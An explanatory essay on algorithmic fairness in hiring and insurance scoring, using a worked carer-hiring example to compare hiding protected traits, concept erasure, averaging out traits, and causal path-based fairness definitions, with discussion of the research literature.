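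Hellman's principle can apply to the insurer even if, as the insurer might reply, it did nothing to the tenant and owes her no compensation. In a 2020 draft, Hellman distinguishes a duty to compensate victims from a limit on how people may treat them now, and the principle is such a limit.

Other reasons can outweigh the principle, so it cannot by itself support an absolute ban. It also covers only disadvantages that began with an injustice. It may cover women who do most of the caring because employers pay them less than their partners. Someone who inherits the gene for Huntington's disease is unlucky but has not been wronged, so a rule protecting her from higher insurance premiums needs another basis.

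### Who should pay for raising children

That other basis may be a view about who should bear the burden of raising children. Children grow up to pay taxes, staff hospitals and fund pensions, including those of people who never raised a child. Parents already spend money and unpaid time raising them. A hiring score that falls because of pregnancy or childcare adds lost earnings to this burden, most of which usually falls on mothers. On this argument, the burden should be shared more widely, however accurately a model can trace it to particular people.

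US law already spreads some predictable costs in this way. In a 1978 case about a Los Angeles pension plan, which Agan and Starr cite, the Supreme Court held that an employer could not base the plan's terms on the well-founded prediction that women live longer than men.

Many people do not choose to become carers, such as those whose parents develop dementia, so the common reply that parents chose to have children does not apply to them. Even when people did choose, their choice does not settle who should pay for something that benefits everyone.

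A better reply is that a ban on counting caring duties distributes the cost of carers' absences badly, because it falls on whichever firms happen to hire them. Suppose each long absence costs a firm €5,000. In the hiring example, carers are 20 percentage points more likely to take one, so hiring a carer costs an extra €1,000 on average. The state could instead reimburse the €5,000 from taxes, which would spread the cost across everyone and remove the firm's motive for avoiding carers. This kind of transfer fits the economists' approach.

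Reimbursement alone would not change the score. A model trained to predict unbroken attendance would still give carers lower scores, because the payment does not change who was absent. The firm would also have to change what the model predicts, for example to cost after reimbursement.

### When people avoid leave or treatment

People also change what they do when they expect a fact to count against them. An employee may put off seeing a doctor or take less parental leave than she needs. Congress banned the use of genetic information in employment and health insurance in 2008 partly so that people would not avoid genetic tests for fear of discrimination. The philosopher Sophia Moreau would add that people lose a freedom when they have to treat such traits as drawbacks in deciding how to live.

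An accurate model can discourage behaviour that lowers the risk it predicts. Suppose that 100 of a firm's 1,000 employees have depression and that half of them are in treatment. The chance of a long absence is 30% for those with untreated depression, 15% for those in treatment and 5% for everyone else. If the model has only treatment records, it forecasts a 15% risk for people in treatment and about 6% for the other 950 employees, most of whom don't have depression. An employee with depression who starts treatment therefore halves her real risk but more than doubles her forecast risk.

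People may avoid treatment if their records will count against them, which is a problem for the claim that a planner should always use all the data. Rambachan and colleagues treat people's characteristics as given, so in their model nobody avoids a doctor because of how a score will be used. If people can respond this way, a planner may do better by promising in advance to ignore treatment records, even though the records would improve her forecasts. The size of the benefit depends on how many people would otherwise avoid treatment.

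### When the decision maker profits from the penalty

The planner in the economists' main argument wants a fair result and sets the cut-offs herself. A public employment service could be in that position. A private employer that saves money by rejecting carers has no reason to lower its cut-off for them, so a regulator would have to require it.

Rambachan and colleagues conclude that if firms must disclose their data, training method and decision rule, a regulator should let them use any predictive characteristic except group membership itself, and that discrimination then falls to zero. If firms disclose only the decision rule, the regulator cannot tell whether a firm uses a characteristic because it predicts performance or because it screens out the disadvantaged group.

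This result does not cover caring and pregnancy because of two assumptions. The economists assume that group membership predicts nothing once the other relevant characteristics are known, but in the hiring example caring lowers the chance of success by 20 points among people with identical CVs. They also assume that the regulator wants no more equality than a firm without prejudice would produce, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. They define a firm as discriminatory only if it values the same outcome less when a member of the disadvantaged group produces it, so a firm that turned away every carer purely because of forecast absences would not be discriminating.

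A regulator could instead ban some of a model's inputs or blur them, for example by adding noise. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, study such a regulator when the firm building the model cares only about accuracy. Under fairly weak conditions, the regulator can achieve the same outcome she would have chosen if she had built the model herself. If the firm may use group membership, banning any other input that affects decisions makes the outcome worse by every standard of fairness and accuracy they consider. A further ban can be justified when the firm may not use group membership. By that reasoning, a regulator who keeps the carer field out of a hiring model might be right to ban CV gaps too.

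Liang and colleagues measure unfairness as the difference between two groups' average errors. A model that predicts absences equally well for carers and for everyone else is fair by this measure, but it can still reject every carer.

The remaining option is to regulate results. *Fairness Drift* (2026) reports Chen and Liu's finding that banning protected characteristics from pricing algorithms can leave a disparity in place, and that requiring parity between groups can avoid this. In hiring, parity would mean selecting similar shares of carers and other applicants with comparable qualifications. The regulator can enforce this only if it knows who the carers are. New York City requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses an automated hiring tool, but the audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, not by caring duties. Applicants could disclose their caring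 duties, but they have good reason not to tell a firm that profits from rejecting carers.

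## Hiding the trait from the model, or using it and averaging it out

A common remedy is to hide the trait from the model. An employer that never asks about caring duties, for example, has no record of them to misuse. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), a law article on risk scores in US criminal justice, found that all the commonly used tools exclude race and that many also exclude facts correlated with it, such as employment and education. The opposite remedy is to record the trait, use it to fit the model, and then remove its contribution from every score. Supporters of both remedies want scores that give the trait no weight, but disagree about whether a developer needs data on the trait to produce them.

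### The case for hiding

Hiding a trait from a model is simple, and outsiders can check that it was done. The Public Safety Assessment, which at least 40 US jurisdictions had adopted by 2020, forecasts whether a defendant released before trial will be rearrested or miss a court date. It uses nine facts, including age, the current charge and earlier convictions. A defence lawyer can read the list and confirm that it leaves out race, gender, education, socioeconomic status and neighbourhood.

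Hiding the trait also protects privacy, but it can make bias harder to study. In September 2021 the Danish job site Jobindex stopped asking new users for their age and gender. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) therefore had to infer the missing genders from first names, using about 600,000 users who had reported both, and some names didn't indicate a gender. Caring duties, such as looking after a parent, would be even harder to infer because first names don't indicate them at all.

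Developers disagree about how much accuracy they lose by hiding the trait. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that created the Public Safety Assessment, says there is "simply no need to choose" between accuracy and fair treatment. Virginia's sentencing commission found that race strongly predicted reoffending but excluded it because race was "standing in" for deprivation that is hard to measure. It acknowledged that this lost some predictive efficiency.

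If hiding the trait lowers accuracy only slightly, the trait may have added little information, or the model may still infer it from the remaining fields so well that hiding it has failed.

### What the wording of a CV reveals

A CV contains many such clues, even without names. *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents* (Frermann, Njoto and colleagues, 2023) describes an analysis of 2,000 CVs in which men and women in the same occupation worded their skills and education differently. Women used more verbs that suggest low power, such as "assist", "learn" and "need". In a follow-up experiment, machine learning models could still identify an applicant's gender after the researchers removed names and pronouns.

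Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested how accurately a classifier could identify the gender of 24,000 synthetic applicants, half of them women. They used nine language-processing models to turn each applicant's short biography into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Given the embedding and the other CV fields, the classifier was correct for 97% to 99.5% of applicants. After they removed names, pronouns and titles, it was still correct for 74.5% to 80.2%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

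Hiding a trait can remove much of a penalty even when the trait remains fairly easy to predict. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained scoring models on hiring scores with a deliberate gender bias and looked at who ranked in the top 100. The sex with fewer places took between 19 and 25 of them when the models used the original biographies, depending on the embedding, and between 40 and 48 when the explicit words were removed. However, the researchers warn that real CVs contain more varied clues than synthetic ones.

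Developers can go further and delete every word that predicts the trait. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, tried this on 709,000 CVs from IT firms. Deleting gendered words removed much of the information about gender, but past a certain point, further deletion made the screening model less accurate. Deleting the CV gap in the earlier hiring example had the same drawback. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* concludes that a ban on using race and everything correlated with it is unlikely to work, because nearly all inputs correlate with race.

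### Erasing the trait inside the model

Instead of deleting words, a developer can try to remove the trait from the numbers that a model computes from them. One method, adversarial training, uses a second network that tries to predict gender from the model's internal representation. The developer trains the main model to score applicants accurately while making that prediction fail. In Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys's experiment with the original biographies, this raised the less successful sex's share of the top 100 places to between 26 and 41, less than simple editing achieved. With the edited biographies, it brought no consistent improvement. Adversarial training also doesn't guarantee that the trait is gone, since a stronger network might still predict gender where the first one failed.

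*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which changes the representation as little as possible while making its average the same for people with and without the trait. This guarantees that no linear model, meaning one that multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds the results, can predict the trait better than by giving everyone the same guess. The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to fit the eraser, and a nonlinear model may still recover the trait.

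In the hiring example, suppose the only field is the CV gap, coded as 1 or 0, and it averages 0.8 among carers and 0.1 among others. An eraser that does not take carer status as an input can meet the guarantee of equal averages only by giving everyone the same value, which deletes all information about CV gaps. An embedding with hundreds of numbers loses much less, because the eraser removes only one direction from it.

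*LEACE* also describes a variant for developers who know each person's trait. In the example, this variant would change the value of a gap to 0.44 for carers and 1.14 for everyone else, and the value of no gap to −0.56 and 0.14 respectively. Both groups would then average 0.24. A linear model fitted to the new field would deduct 4 points per unit, the gap's true effect, and carers would score as well on average as everyone else. But the model would equalise the averages by giving carers 2.8 points more than non-carers with identical CVs. Because the four values all differ, a nonlinear model could also identify every carer and restore the whole penalty.

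He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. Their argument can be put in terms of the hiring example:

1. Carers complete the year less often than others.
2. Suppose that a linear score still distinguishes people who will complete the year from people who will not.
3. If carers and others with the same outcome had the same average score, carers would have a lower average overall, because fewer of them succeed.
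4. Erasure makes the overall averages equal, so carers and others with the same outcome must have different average scores.

A developer who erases the trait from the whole population therefore has to either give up the linear prediction or leave the trait detectable among people with the same outcome. He and colleagues found the trait still detectable in a study of chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the trait to be erased was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. After erasure, models could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Erasing the trait separately within each diagnosis recovered most of the accuracy that a linear model had lost. In hiring, however, this method would leave carers with lower average scores, because it preserves any difference that follows from their lower success rate.

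As He and colleagues note, fitting any of these erasers requires data on who has the trait. A developer who hides the trait this way therefore gives up the privacy that made hiding attractive.

### Changing the form

An employer can also change what it asks applicants to write. *Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps* (Kristal, Nicks and colleagues, 2023) tested a CV that gives the length of each job instead of its dates, so "March 2011 – March 2016" becomes "5 years". The reader still learns how much experience the applicant has but cannot see gaps between jobs.

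Between October 2019 and March 2020 the researchers applied to 9,022 UK employers in the name of Sarah Smith, a fictitious mother with nine years' experience. They randomly sent each employer one of four CVs. The first showed her in work, the second showed an unexplained gap of two and a half years, the third explained that gap as time spent looking after her children, and the fourth gave the number of years she had worked in each job instead of dates. The rate of positive replies to the fourth CV was about 5 percentage points higher than to either CV with a gap (a relative increase of about 15%) and 2.9 points higher than to the CV showing her in work (about 8%).

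The trial is weak evidence that hiding the gap removed a penalty. The Behavioural Insights Team, the research organisation that ran it, reports that the 2-point difference between dated CVs with and without a gap was not statistically significant. The new format also did better than CVs that had no gap to hide, so hiding the gap cannot be the whole explanation.

Part of the improvement probably also came from showing the applicant's experience more clearly. In online experiments by Kristal and colleagues, the applicant had ten years' experience. People who saw the new format remembered 9.4 years on average, while those who saw dates remembered 8.4. In the field trial, every version of the CV identified the applicant as a mother, and the cover letters differed as well as the CVs. An interviewer might still ask about dates later.

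A model would not need a reminder of the ten years, so only hiding the gap would affect its score. In the hiring example, if every CV omitted dates and no other field revealed caring, all applicants would score 0.75 and the firm would interview them all. The firm would no longer have the 4 points of information about rusty skills, which seems a small loss.

This works only if everyone uses the format. If it is optional, people with gaps have the most reason to choose it, and a model could use missing dates as a proxy for a gap. Kristal and colleagues suggest that employers ask all applicants for years worked, and the Behavioural Insights Team suggests that job sites stop requiring dates. Employers would also have to leave out dates of birth and graduation, because a model could use them to estimate the gap.

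### Using the trait and then averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that removes proxy effects and keeps more accuracy than banning every contentious field. The developer does the following:

1. Fit the model to past cases with all the fields, including the trait.
2. Score each new applicant once for every value of the trait, leaving the other fields as they are.
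3. Average those scores, using the trait's share of the whole population as the weights for everyone.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, arrived at essentially the same procedure and gave it a mathematical justification. Write D for the trait, X for the other fields and Y for the target. The full model estimates

μ(x, d) = E[Y | X = x, D = d].

A model without the trait field gives the score

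μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x),

where the sum runs over the values of the trait. Averaging out gives

h(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d).

The only difference is that averaging out the trait replaces P(d | x), the probability of the trait given the person's other fields, with P(d), the trait's share of the population. A model without access to the trait implicitly estimates it through P(d | x).

In the hiring example, an applicant with a gap has a 56% chance of success if they are a carer and a 76% chance if they are not. A fifth of applicants are carers, so the averaged score for an applicant with a gap is 0.2 × 0.56 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.72. For an applicant without a gap, it is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.76. The gap lowers the score only by its own effect of 4 points, and everyone scores above the firm's cut-off of 0.70.

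| What the developer does | Score without a gap | Score with a gap | Carers' average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the carer field | 0.789 | 0.627 | 11.4 points |
| Hides the carer and gap fields | 0.750 | 0.750 | none |
| Averages out caring | 0.760 | 0.720 | 2.8 points |

Averaging out the trait makes the scores less accurate as forecasts. It predicts that about 173 of the 240 applicants with a gap will succeed, but only about 150 will. It underestimates successes among the other 760 by the same number, so the overall total is right. This may not matter to an employer who uses the scores to rank applicants, but one who uses them to plan cover for absences should keep the full forecast for that purpose.

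Lindholm and colleagues treat a group's overall disadvantage as a separate matter from proxy discrimination, so they do not present a remaining gap like the carers' 2.8 points as a defect. Anyone who thinks carers should not lose even those points has to argue that a gap caused by caring is different from other gaps. The method also takes no account of past injustice. If carers had done better than other employees, it would have removed their advantage in the same way.

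Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the effect with an invented health insurance portfolio in which women make up 85% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers. Women also claim more often than men with the same smoking habits. An insurer that ignores gender expects 0.229 claims per smoker, because it attributes part of the women's extra claims to smoking. Averaging out gender lowers this to 0.200 and raises expected claims per non-smoker from 0.176 to 0.184. Some evidence also comes from real prices. Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* reports that, in one motor insurance portfolio, standard models would charge young members of an ethnic minority more than if ethnicity had no direct or indirect effect on prices.

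### Finding data on the trait

A developer who averages out a trait needs data on it only when fitting the model. The firm could therefore use past employees' leave records to learn how caring for relatives affects attendance, then score applicants without asking whether they are carers. But the people it hired may differ from the people who apply, and the leave records don't identify carers who used annual leave to look after a parent.

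Applicants may refuse to disclose the trait, and the law may forbid the firm to ask about it. Prince and Schwarcz list compulsory collection of trait data as a possible remedy. A less intrusive option is to work with partial data. Lindholm and colleagues, in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), designed a neural network that predicts claims for each value of the trait and also predicts the trait where it is missing. On synthetic data it did much better than a model fitted only to customers with complete records. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the method to data that conceals individuals' true answers to protect their privacy.

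Wrong data does more damage than missing data. Suppose half the carers in the firm's records never disclosed their caring duties and the firm recorded them as non-carers. Half of the supposed non-carers with a gap are then actually carers, so the full model gives that group a 66% chance of success instead of 76%. After averaging out, applicants score 0.775 without a gap and 0.650 with one. The difference is 12.5 points, compared with 16.3 when the firm simply hid the field. Recording half the carers removes less than a third of the caring penalty, and everyone with a gap is again below the cut-off.

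Guessing the trait from other fields may not help either. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) discusses a common US method that estimates race from surname and address, and warns that such guesses can give misleading estimates of a model's unfairness when the other fields do not fully identify the group. If the firm infers caring only from the CV gap, its guess adds no information beyond the gap, so no model can separate the two effects, as averaging out requires.

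### When the trait changes what other fields mean

The hiring example is unusually easy because a gap means the same 4-point drop for carers and other people. Suppose instead that a gap lowers a non-carer's chance of success from 80% to 70%, perhaps because many non-carers with gaps lost a job through poor work, while carers have a 60% chance with or without one. Averaging out now gives scores of 0.76 without a gap and 0.68 with one. The firm would reject everyone with a gap, including 80% of the carers, even though a gap makes no difference to a carer's chance of success.

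The result depends on the weights. Scoring everyone as a carer would remove the gap's effect, while scoring everyone as a non-carer would raise it to 10 points. Lindholm and colleagues allow the developer to choose any fixed weights. The population shares are the natural choice, but in their smoking example these left total prices about 1% below total claims. The insurer could correct this by counting women as 48.3% of customers instead of 44.8%. That is a sensible way to balance an insurer's books, but an employer can't use it to decide how much a carer's gap should count. When the trait changes the meaning of other fields, someone has to make that decision on other grounds.

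The method cannot be applied directly when a file contains an entry that only people with the trait have. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a degree from a girls' college. To average out gender, an insurer needs the expected claims of a man with that degree, and there are no such men. In hiring, a record of maternity leave or a carer's allowance creates the same problem. The developer can either drop the field, which means going back to hiding the trait, or make an assumption that no data can test, which is that the trait has the same effect whatever else the file contains.

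Such gaps in the data are more common when a firm averages out several traits at once. To average out caring responsibilities, pregnancy and disability, it needs to know how applicants with every combination of the three would perform, and some combinations will be rare. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes handling several protected traits together, using a kind of average called a barycentre.

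Free text is the hardest case, because hardly any two CVs are alike. A network like the one Lindholm and colleagues designed could read a CV and produce one forecast for a carer and another for a non-carer, and the firm could average the two. But if the CV says "I am returning to work after looking after my mother", no non-carer in the data has a CV like it, so the firm has no past cases against which to check the second forecast. Deleting such explicit sentences first would make averaging out more reliable, because some non-carers would share the clues that remain.

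## Forbidding some causal paths from the trait to the decision

In the hiring example, averaging out caring left carers 2.8 points behind other applicants, because carers have more CV gaps and a gap slightly lowers anyone's chance of success. An employer might accept that difference as a fair judgement about skills that have weakened during the gap. A carer might answer that caring caused the gap, so she is still being penalised for caring. Since 2017, computer scientists have tried to make this disagreement precise by drawing the causal paths from a trait to a decision and forbidding some of them.

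### How causal diagrams work

A causal diagram joins variables with arrows. An arrow means that changing the variable at its tail would change the variable at its head, even if the other variables stayed the same. In the hiring example, two routes lead from caring to success in the job:

caring → success

caring → CV gap → success

A *path* is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. The direct path might represent days lost when a parent falls ill, and the longer one, through the CV gap, represents skills that faded during a career break. The CV gap is a *mediator*, a variable that passes on part of the trait's effect. It is also a *descendant* of caring, because a path leads from caring to it. If a model forecasts success accurately, its scores will reflect the effects of both paths.

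Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define a causal model as a set of observed variables, a set of background factors that none of those variables cause, and a function that computes each observed variable from its causes. One function would use an applicant's caring duties and background factors, such as a recession, to determine whether she has an employment gap. An *intervention*, such as do(caring = 0), replaces one variable's function with a fixed value and leaves the other functions unchanged.

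The effect of an intervention can differ sharply from a correlation. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, imagine an employer who prefers men and is less likely to hire people with a criminal conviction. A conviction cuts a man's chance of being hired from 20% to 6% and a woman's from 5% to 1%. Yet the employer hires 6.0% of applicants with a conviction and 5.2% of those without one, because 99% of the men have a conviction, compared with 1% of the women. If a lottery decided who had a conviction, the employer would hire 3.5% of those with one and 12.5% of those without. Sex is a *confounder* here, a common cause of conviction and hiring that distorts the correlation between them.

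A causal model can also answer a question about one person, such as whether a particular carer would have a CV gap if she had nobody to look after. Kusner and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Use what is known about her to infer her background factors.
2. Set caring to 0.
3. Recompute everything that depends on caring, keeping the background factors fixed.

If she lost her job in a recession before her mother fell ill, she would probably have a gap either way.

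### Three ways to write the rule

The strictest proposal forbids every path. Write A for the trait, X for the other fields, U for the background factors and Ŷ for the score. Kusner and colleagues call a score counterfactually fair if, for everyone with A = a and X = x, every score y and every other possible value a′ of the trait,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

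The subscript A←a′ means that the trait takes the value a′ and its descendants change accordingly. A carer must therefore have the same chance of each score as she would have had without caring duties, even if she would then have had no gap. The simplest way to comply is to use only information that does not descend from the trait.

Deleting the trait field does not block causal paths that run through other fields. In one published example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of a certain race prefer red cars but drive as safely as anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges members of that race.

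Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, let people classify the trait's descendants. A *resolving variable* is one that the trait influences in a way that they accept as non-discriminatory. A score shows "unresolved discrimination" if some path from the trait reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues use "proxy" more narrowly than the usual statistical sense, for a descendant of the trait that people have decided should not affect the score. A score R avoids discrimination based on a proxy P if, for all values p and p′,

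P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)).

A sceptic forbids every path from the trait to the decision unless a resolving variable justifies it, while someone with a more benevolent view allows every path that does not pass through a proxy.

Deleting a proxy's field may not be enough to remove its influence. Suppose a CV gap lowers an applicant's typing test result by 5 marks, and the model adds one point to the applicant's score for each mark. If the employer has labelled the gap a proxy, the model must add 5 points to the scores of applicants with a gap, so that the gap has no overall effect on the score.

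The most flexible proposal limits the *path-specific effect*, the part of a trait's effect that runs through a chosen route. For a single mediator M, write Y(a, M(a′)) for the outcome if the trait were a but the mediator took the value it would have had under a′. Nabi and Shpitser use the standard definitions:

direct effect = E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′)]

indirect effect = E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, M(a′))].

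The method fits the model that stays closest to the data while keeping the forbidden effect within set limits, usually at zero. To score a new applicant, it averages over the mediators on forbidden paths, which discards the information about those mediators in the applicant's own file.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, correct the mediators. Suppose the file records months out of work, and caring adds 18 months to each carer's total. If the employer forbids the path from caring to the decision through the gap, their method would score a carer with a 24-month gap as if it had lasted 6 months, the part unrelated to caring.

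### Splitting the carers' penalty

In the hiring example, the formulas divide the carers' 22.8-point disadvantage exactly between the two paths. Non-carers average 0.796 and carers 0.568. Carers with the non-carers' rate of gaps would average 0.80 − 0.20 − 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.596, so the direct path accounts for 20 points. The path through the gap accounts for the other 0.04 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.028, or 2.8 points.

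| Rule | Direct path (20 points) | Path through the gap (2.8 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Gap labelled a resolving variable | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Gap labelled a proxy | Permitted, unless the carer field is also a proxy | Forbidden |
| Path-specific limit | Depends on the paths chosen | Depends on the paths chosen |

Averaging out caring gives the same result as the rule that accepts the gap as evidence of lost practice.

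### Who decides which paths are fair

Every rule in the table fits the same diagram and numbers. The employer who wants to count lost practice and the carer who objects could agree on every arrow and on the 2.8 points, and still disagree about whether the gap may count. The diagram helps them see where they disagree, but they need a legal or moral norm to settle it.

Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of which paths to forbid "domain specific". A fitness test may be appropriate when hiring construction workers but inappropriate when hiring accountants, although in both cases the path runs from sex to the test result to the decision. *PopResume* (2026), which measures path-specific effects in AI systems that screen CVs, divides mediators into job-relevant qualifications and demographic proxies. It borrows this division from US legal doctrine and notes that how the paths are interpreted depends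 on the legal and social context. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) likewise says that path-specific fairness leaves institutions to decide which paths are admissible.

People can disagree about which paths in the same causal diagram are unfair. In the best-known example in this literature, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of men and 35% of women who applied to its graduate programmes in the 1970s. Most of that gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. Chiappa and Gillam consider an effect of gender through choice of department not unfair. A critic could reply that women choose departments under social pressure, and that a university shares the blame if it funds the departments they choose poorly.

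### Working out the paths from data

A counterfactual test shows how a score responds to each input, but finding out how caregiving changed those inputs is much harder.

Suppose some people become carers because they are already out of work and their employed siblings are too busy. The arrow then runs from the gap to caring. The same records of 1,000 applicants fit this diagram equally well, but caring now has no effect through the gap. Its total effect is 20 points instead of 22.8, and counterfactual fairness would allow the employer to count gaps in full. Kilbertus and colleagues proved more generally that, even when everyone agrees on the resolving variables, no test based only on the observed data can always determine whether the most accurate model shows unresolved discrimination.

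Software that infers diagrams from data does not remove the difficulty. *Causal Humility* (2026) applies three such algorithms to the same US income data and treats the resulting diagrams as competing representations, none of them established as true. It proposes that developers publish a "Causal Card" listing the diagrams they considered, their assumptions and any contested variables, such as marital status. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) tested methods based on language models and on classical statistics, and found that none reliably recovered the path on which a conclusion about fairness depended. When a diagram omits a path, the analysis assigns that path an effect of zero, so an auditor may mistake the omission for evidence of fairness.

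An unrecorded confounder causes a different problem. If ill health leads to both CV gaps and lower success, but nobody recorded it, the developer cannot tell how much of the 4-point deduction comes from the gap. Nabi and Shpitser say that the developer then needs further assumptions, and that in fields such as predicting reoffending, "failure today and a better method tomorrow is preferable to an improper correction".

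Counterfactuals about individuals require still more, including assumptions that even a randomised experiment on caring could not test, because nobody can observe the same person in both conditions. Caring raises the rate of gaps from 10% to 80%. Among carers with a gap, the share who would have had one anyway could be anything from zero to 12.5%, depending on how many of the people who would have a gap without caring duties would also have one as carers. Silva (2024) notes in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that causal models can agree on all observations and all experiments and still permit different counterfactually fair scores.

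Silva was replying to *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022), which argues that developers could skip the diagram and equalise selection rates between groups. The hiring example supports Silva. If the firm fills 760 places by taking 76% of carers and 76% of others, and within each group prefers people without a gap, it satisfies parity. But a carer with a gap has a 70% chance of a place, and would have had about a 74% chance on average if she had not been a carer. This assumes that anyone who would have a gap without caring duties would also have one with them.

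Researchers have several ways to deal with missing knowledge. One is to report a range for effects that the data cannot determine exactly, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) develops a method for doing this. Another is to test whether the data contradict a claim of fairness. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that if admissions satisfy one path-based version of counterfactual fairness, only certain patterns can appear in the data. A university's records can therefore refute a claim of fairness, though passing the test does not prove it.

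Developers can also measure effects through groups of variables rather than along individual paths. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) groups variables into confounders and mediators and shows that, under the assumptions of its standard diagram, ordinary records are enough to calculate the direct effect, the effect through all mediators together, and the part due to confounding. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) works with clusters of variables when only part of the diagram is known. These methods suit an employer who wants to forbid only the direct path, but they are less useful for permitting the path through lost skills while forbidding one through part-time work, for example, because both would belong to the same group of mediators.

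### Whether a trait is a separate cause

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the diagrams themselves. The calculations assume *modularity*, meaning that someone could change one causal link without affecting the others. Their example is a diagram with arrows from "Catholic" to attending Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible. Modularity implies that Catholicism would otherwise stay the same if every Catholic went to synagogue on Saturdays instead of Mass on Sundays. They find this absurd because such practices and beliefs partly make up the religion and are not separate effects of it.

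They argue that sex works similarly. The expectation that men study mathematics is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman, so an analyst cannot hold department choice fixed and measure the effect of sex on its own. They say a university that rejected people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally, but not wrongly in the way that sex discrimination is wrong, because earlobes don't affect how people are treated elsewhere. On this view, sex discrimination is wrong because of the social patterns that the diagram separates from sex and labels as its effects.

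The objection is weaker for pregnancy and many illnesses. A pregnancy starts at a particular time and leads to medical appointments and a birth through bodily processes. A government can lengthen or shorten maternity leave without changing what pregnancy is, so the link from pregnancy to absence looks modular. But employers may assume that pregnant women are less committed to their work, and that assumption is part of the social meaning of pregnancy in the same way as the expectations about mathematics. Disability falls in between, since a wheelchair user's difficulties at work depend partly on whether the building has stairs.

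Caring is harder to separate from its supposed effects. Looking after a parent all day means not being in paid work. The gap in a carer's CV is a record of the caring, so a causal arrow from caring to the gap is misleading. The figure of 2.8 points makes sense only for carers who could have kept their jobs.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that counterfactual fairness requires an analyst to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. This choice matters even for pregnancy, because an applicant who is not pregnant now might be planning a baby for next year or might never want one, and the two cases imply different forecasts of leave.

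Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving the trait alone and changing what the decision maker sees. Weinberger, in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, observes that many experiments on discrimination vary a signal of race rather than race itself, much as a researcher might add a parental gap to a CV. He argues that whether something counts as a signal of race depends partly on sociological and normative questions. In a later paper, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) examine the common practice of defining the effect of race as the effect of perceived race and equating that with discriminatory treatment. They note that if the effect of perceived race is equivalent to discriminatory treatment, such studies could establish or discredit claims in court. For a scoring model, varying signals covers only the fields that somebody has recognised as signals.

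### Policies that everyone could improve on

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, accept the causal diagrams but object to the policies that result from causal definitions of fairness. They simulated 100,000 college applicants and compared policies by how many students would graduate and how many came from a disadvantaged racial group. For each definition they tested, another policy produced both more graduates and more diversity than the policy that satisfied the definition. Anyone who valued graduation and valued or was neutral about diversity would have preferred that other policy. Economists call the worse policy strongly Pareto dominated.

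Under counterfactual fairness, the college had to admit every applicant with the same probability. The proof for a simple case is short:

1. Take the type of applicant with the highest chance of admission.
2. The rule requires this chance to equal the average chance of the people that applicant might have been in the other group.
3. An average can equal the maximum only if everyone included in it has the maximum chance.
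4. If applicants of every type might have been any type in the other group, the same reasoning extends to everyone, so all chances are equal.

When Nilforoshan and colleagues added age, which race does not affect, the rule allowed the college to select by age alone and still ignore test scores.

The same thing happens in the hiring example. The firm knows only who is a carer and who has a gap, and counterfactual fairness forces it to fill its 760 places by lottery. On average it hires 152 carers, and about 570 of its hires succeed. If it instead hired 160 carers and 600 others, taking people without a gap first in each group, it would have more carers and slightly more successful hires, about 571.

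Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that such dominance holds for almost every distribution of applicants, given some assumptions. The people judging the policy must agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on which applicants are worth admitting, and may differ only in how much they value diversity. The applicants' expected value to the decision maker must vary continuously. For path-specific rules, the effect of changing the trait along the forbidden paths must also vary from person to person. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that the result can fail when this effect is constant. For example, if race shifted everyone's test score by the same amount, a college could satisfy the rule with cut-offs that differed by that amount.

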